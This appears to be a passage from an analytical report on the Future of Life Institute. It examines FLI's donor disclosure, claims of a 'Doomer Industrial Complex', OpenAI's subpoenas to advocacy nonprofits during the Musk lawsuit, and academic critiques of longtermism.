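Verity does less well because its FAQs don't name its donors. It refers readers to tax returns, but these won't help much because the public copies of a charity's returns normally leave out donors' names. A reader has to guess that FLI might be a donor and then look in FLI's return, which lists the grant as spending.

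These standards are for newsrooms and don't bind FLI, but a funder can write them into its contracts. FLI already makes video creators disclose its support. It could similarly require every news grantee to name it on a public list of donors and to mention the grant in any story about FLI or a law it is campaigning for. It could also promise in writing never to ask to see a story before publication.

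The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has more precise guidance for those creators. A person who promotes a product in a video should disclose the payment in the video, not just in the description below it. The guidance covers commercial endorsements and may not apply to a video about AI policy. FLI could still adopt the rule, which would take one sentence.

### Is there a "Doomer Industrial Complex"?

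The AI industry's allies complain more broadly that a few rich donors manufactured the public's fear of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called this the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict limits on advanced AI. She traces much of their money to Tallinn, Buterin, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried. She puts the total at more than $1 billion and concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

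Her description of the money fits FLI well. Three of the four donors she names have funded it, directly or through a foundation, and one gift has paid for nearly all its spending since 2021. FLI's coalition includes real unions and churches, but FLI chose whom to invite to New Orleans and organised the declaration.

A later report from the Bull Moose Project makes larger claims. According to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, it found that a tight network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and scientific research, so these totals probably include a lot of money unrelated to AI. In the same article, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, an offshoot of the industry's Leading the Future, accuses the "ecosystem" of having no regard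 for the consequences.

Shared donors don't prove that groups coordinate, let alone that they shaped public opinion. Sacks pointed out that 83 per cent of people in a Chinese poll thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans, and blamed "propaganda money" for the gap. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to be evidence of that. FLI's entire marketing budget in 2024 was $1.9 million, about half a cent per American, and many Americans already wanted AI slowed down in 2023.

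Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a better reason to doubt that donors had bought public opinion. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the extinction that the billionaires talk about. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, the public would presumably worry more about extinction.

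Since February 2026, FLI has spent its advertising money on ads about jobs and childhood, so it can't cite the popularity of those worries as proof that it has no influence on them. That argument was stronger in 2025. The worries did come before the ads, though, and FLI was following public opinion more than leading it.

Disagreements among the people involved also weaken the idea of a single network. Buterin, whose gift made FLI rich, publicly rejects its political strategy. FLI has condemned Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested. The super PACs accuse safety groups of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, but Aguirre's demand would stop the company from using AI to build its next models, a practice it has described to investors as a competitive advantage.

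A milder version of the complaint is harder to dismiss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now warns about AI, told the Inquirer that safety advocates aren't trying to help the companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many of them are too cosy with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt those companies. This probably applies less to FLI than to any other large safety group.

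### The OpenAI subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind its critics. He had sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand documents from nonprofits that had opposed the change or supported AI laws. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* counted at least seven that had received subpoenas by October 2025, including FLI, Ekō and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI laws. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. In a US civil case, a company's lawyers can issue one without asking a judge first, and the recipient must comply or pay a lawyer to object.

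In *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, Krietzberg (2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas in early August, one for Encode and one for himself. Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding for the case against Musk.

OpenAI suspected that rivals such as Musk and Meta were funding the opposition. The groups it targeted denied this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Some of the evidence was weak. For example, an elderly couple had to explain that they had named a company after Tesla Street and that Musk knew nothing about it.

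OpenAI had better grounds for asking FLI than most of the others. Musk was FLI's first large donor, he signed its 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he now owns a competitor of OpenAI. If he had been secretly paying FLI to obstruct OpenAI's restructuring, that would have been relevant to the lawsuit. But FLI's accounts make this unlikely, because almost all of its income in 2024 and 2025 came from Lightcone. Musk could have helped in some other way, and a short list of questions about money and contacts would have been enough to find out.

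The recipients and the legal experts who spoke to The Verge thought the subpoenas looked more like a campaign of intimidation that burdened the people who got them. FLI spent $4.4 million on legal and professional services in 2025 and could easily pay lawyers to respond. The same demand could use up much of a small group's annual budget, and the fear of another might keep the group quiet. In this case, FLI's reserve directly protected its independence from an AI company.

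The courts haven't settled whether OpenAI's suspicions were justified. In August 2025 a federal magistrate judge stopped OpenAI, for the time being, from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company and any part Meta had played in the offer (Koenig, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, 2025). In April 2026 OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026).

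The case went to trial that spring. After three weeks of evidence, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that Musk vowed to appeal. Because OpenAI won on a filing deadline, the verdict is not evidence either way on whether Musk had any influence over the nonprofits. No ruling on FLI's own subpoena appears to be public.

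### The academic critics of longtermism

Some academics think FLI's ideas are too close to the AI industry's, however it handles its funding. They object to longtermism, the view that preventing disasters such as human extinction should take priority over short-term causes because so many people could live in the future. The philosopher Émile Torres groups longtermism with transhumanism, effective altruism and other beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL. According to InfluenceWatch's summary, Torres argues that FLI shares the AI builders' dream of immortal, space-faring post-humans and differs from them mainly in worrying about the dangers of pursuing it.

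Other critics argue that FLI's focus on future threats distracts from harms such as job losses. They also think its proposed limits on open-source models would help the largest companies keep their advantages, a fear Buterin shares.

The best evidence for the critics is how many people belong to both the group developing AI and the group warning about it. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, the journalist Josh Marshall writes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere in both groups. Tallinn, for example, became worried about AI after a four-hour talk in 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Through that institute he met Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He then put money into both AI companies and their critics. If both sides of a debate come from one small circle,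 they may share assumptions that neither questions, such as the belief that superintelligence is coming soon.

Torres's description fits the FLI of 2022 quite well. In the winning world of its first contest, people move their minds into more durable bodies and live in huge structures around the sun. The description fits badly in 2026, because FLI now wants to prohibit superintelligence, campaigns under the slogan "Protect what's human", and works with bishops and trade unionists who have no interest in a post-human future. Its directors may still privately hope for such a future, but a ban would delay it.

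The complaint that FLI neglects present harms is also somewhat weaker now. Tegmark told Reuters in 2023 that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and FLI's advertisements and coalition have since done more about jobs and children. FLI may have adopted these subjects because they are popular, as a critic could argue. That would matter if FLI dropped them when it had to choose between a law on chatbots and a law on superintelligence.

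Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that the flood of money to the opposing camps has polarised the field. She said politicians now treat AI safety as something to support or resist, when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention. Groups that work on discrimination or surveillance have no gift like Buterin's. Even if FLI is sincere and independent of every donor and company, the amount it spends can still influence which problems the public hears about.
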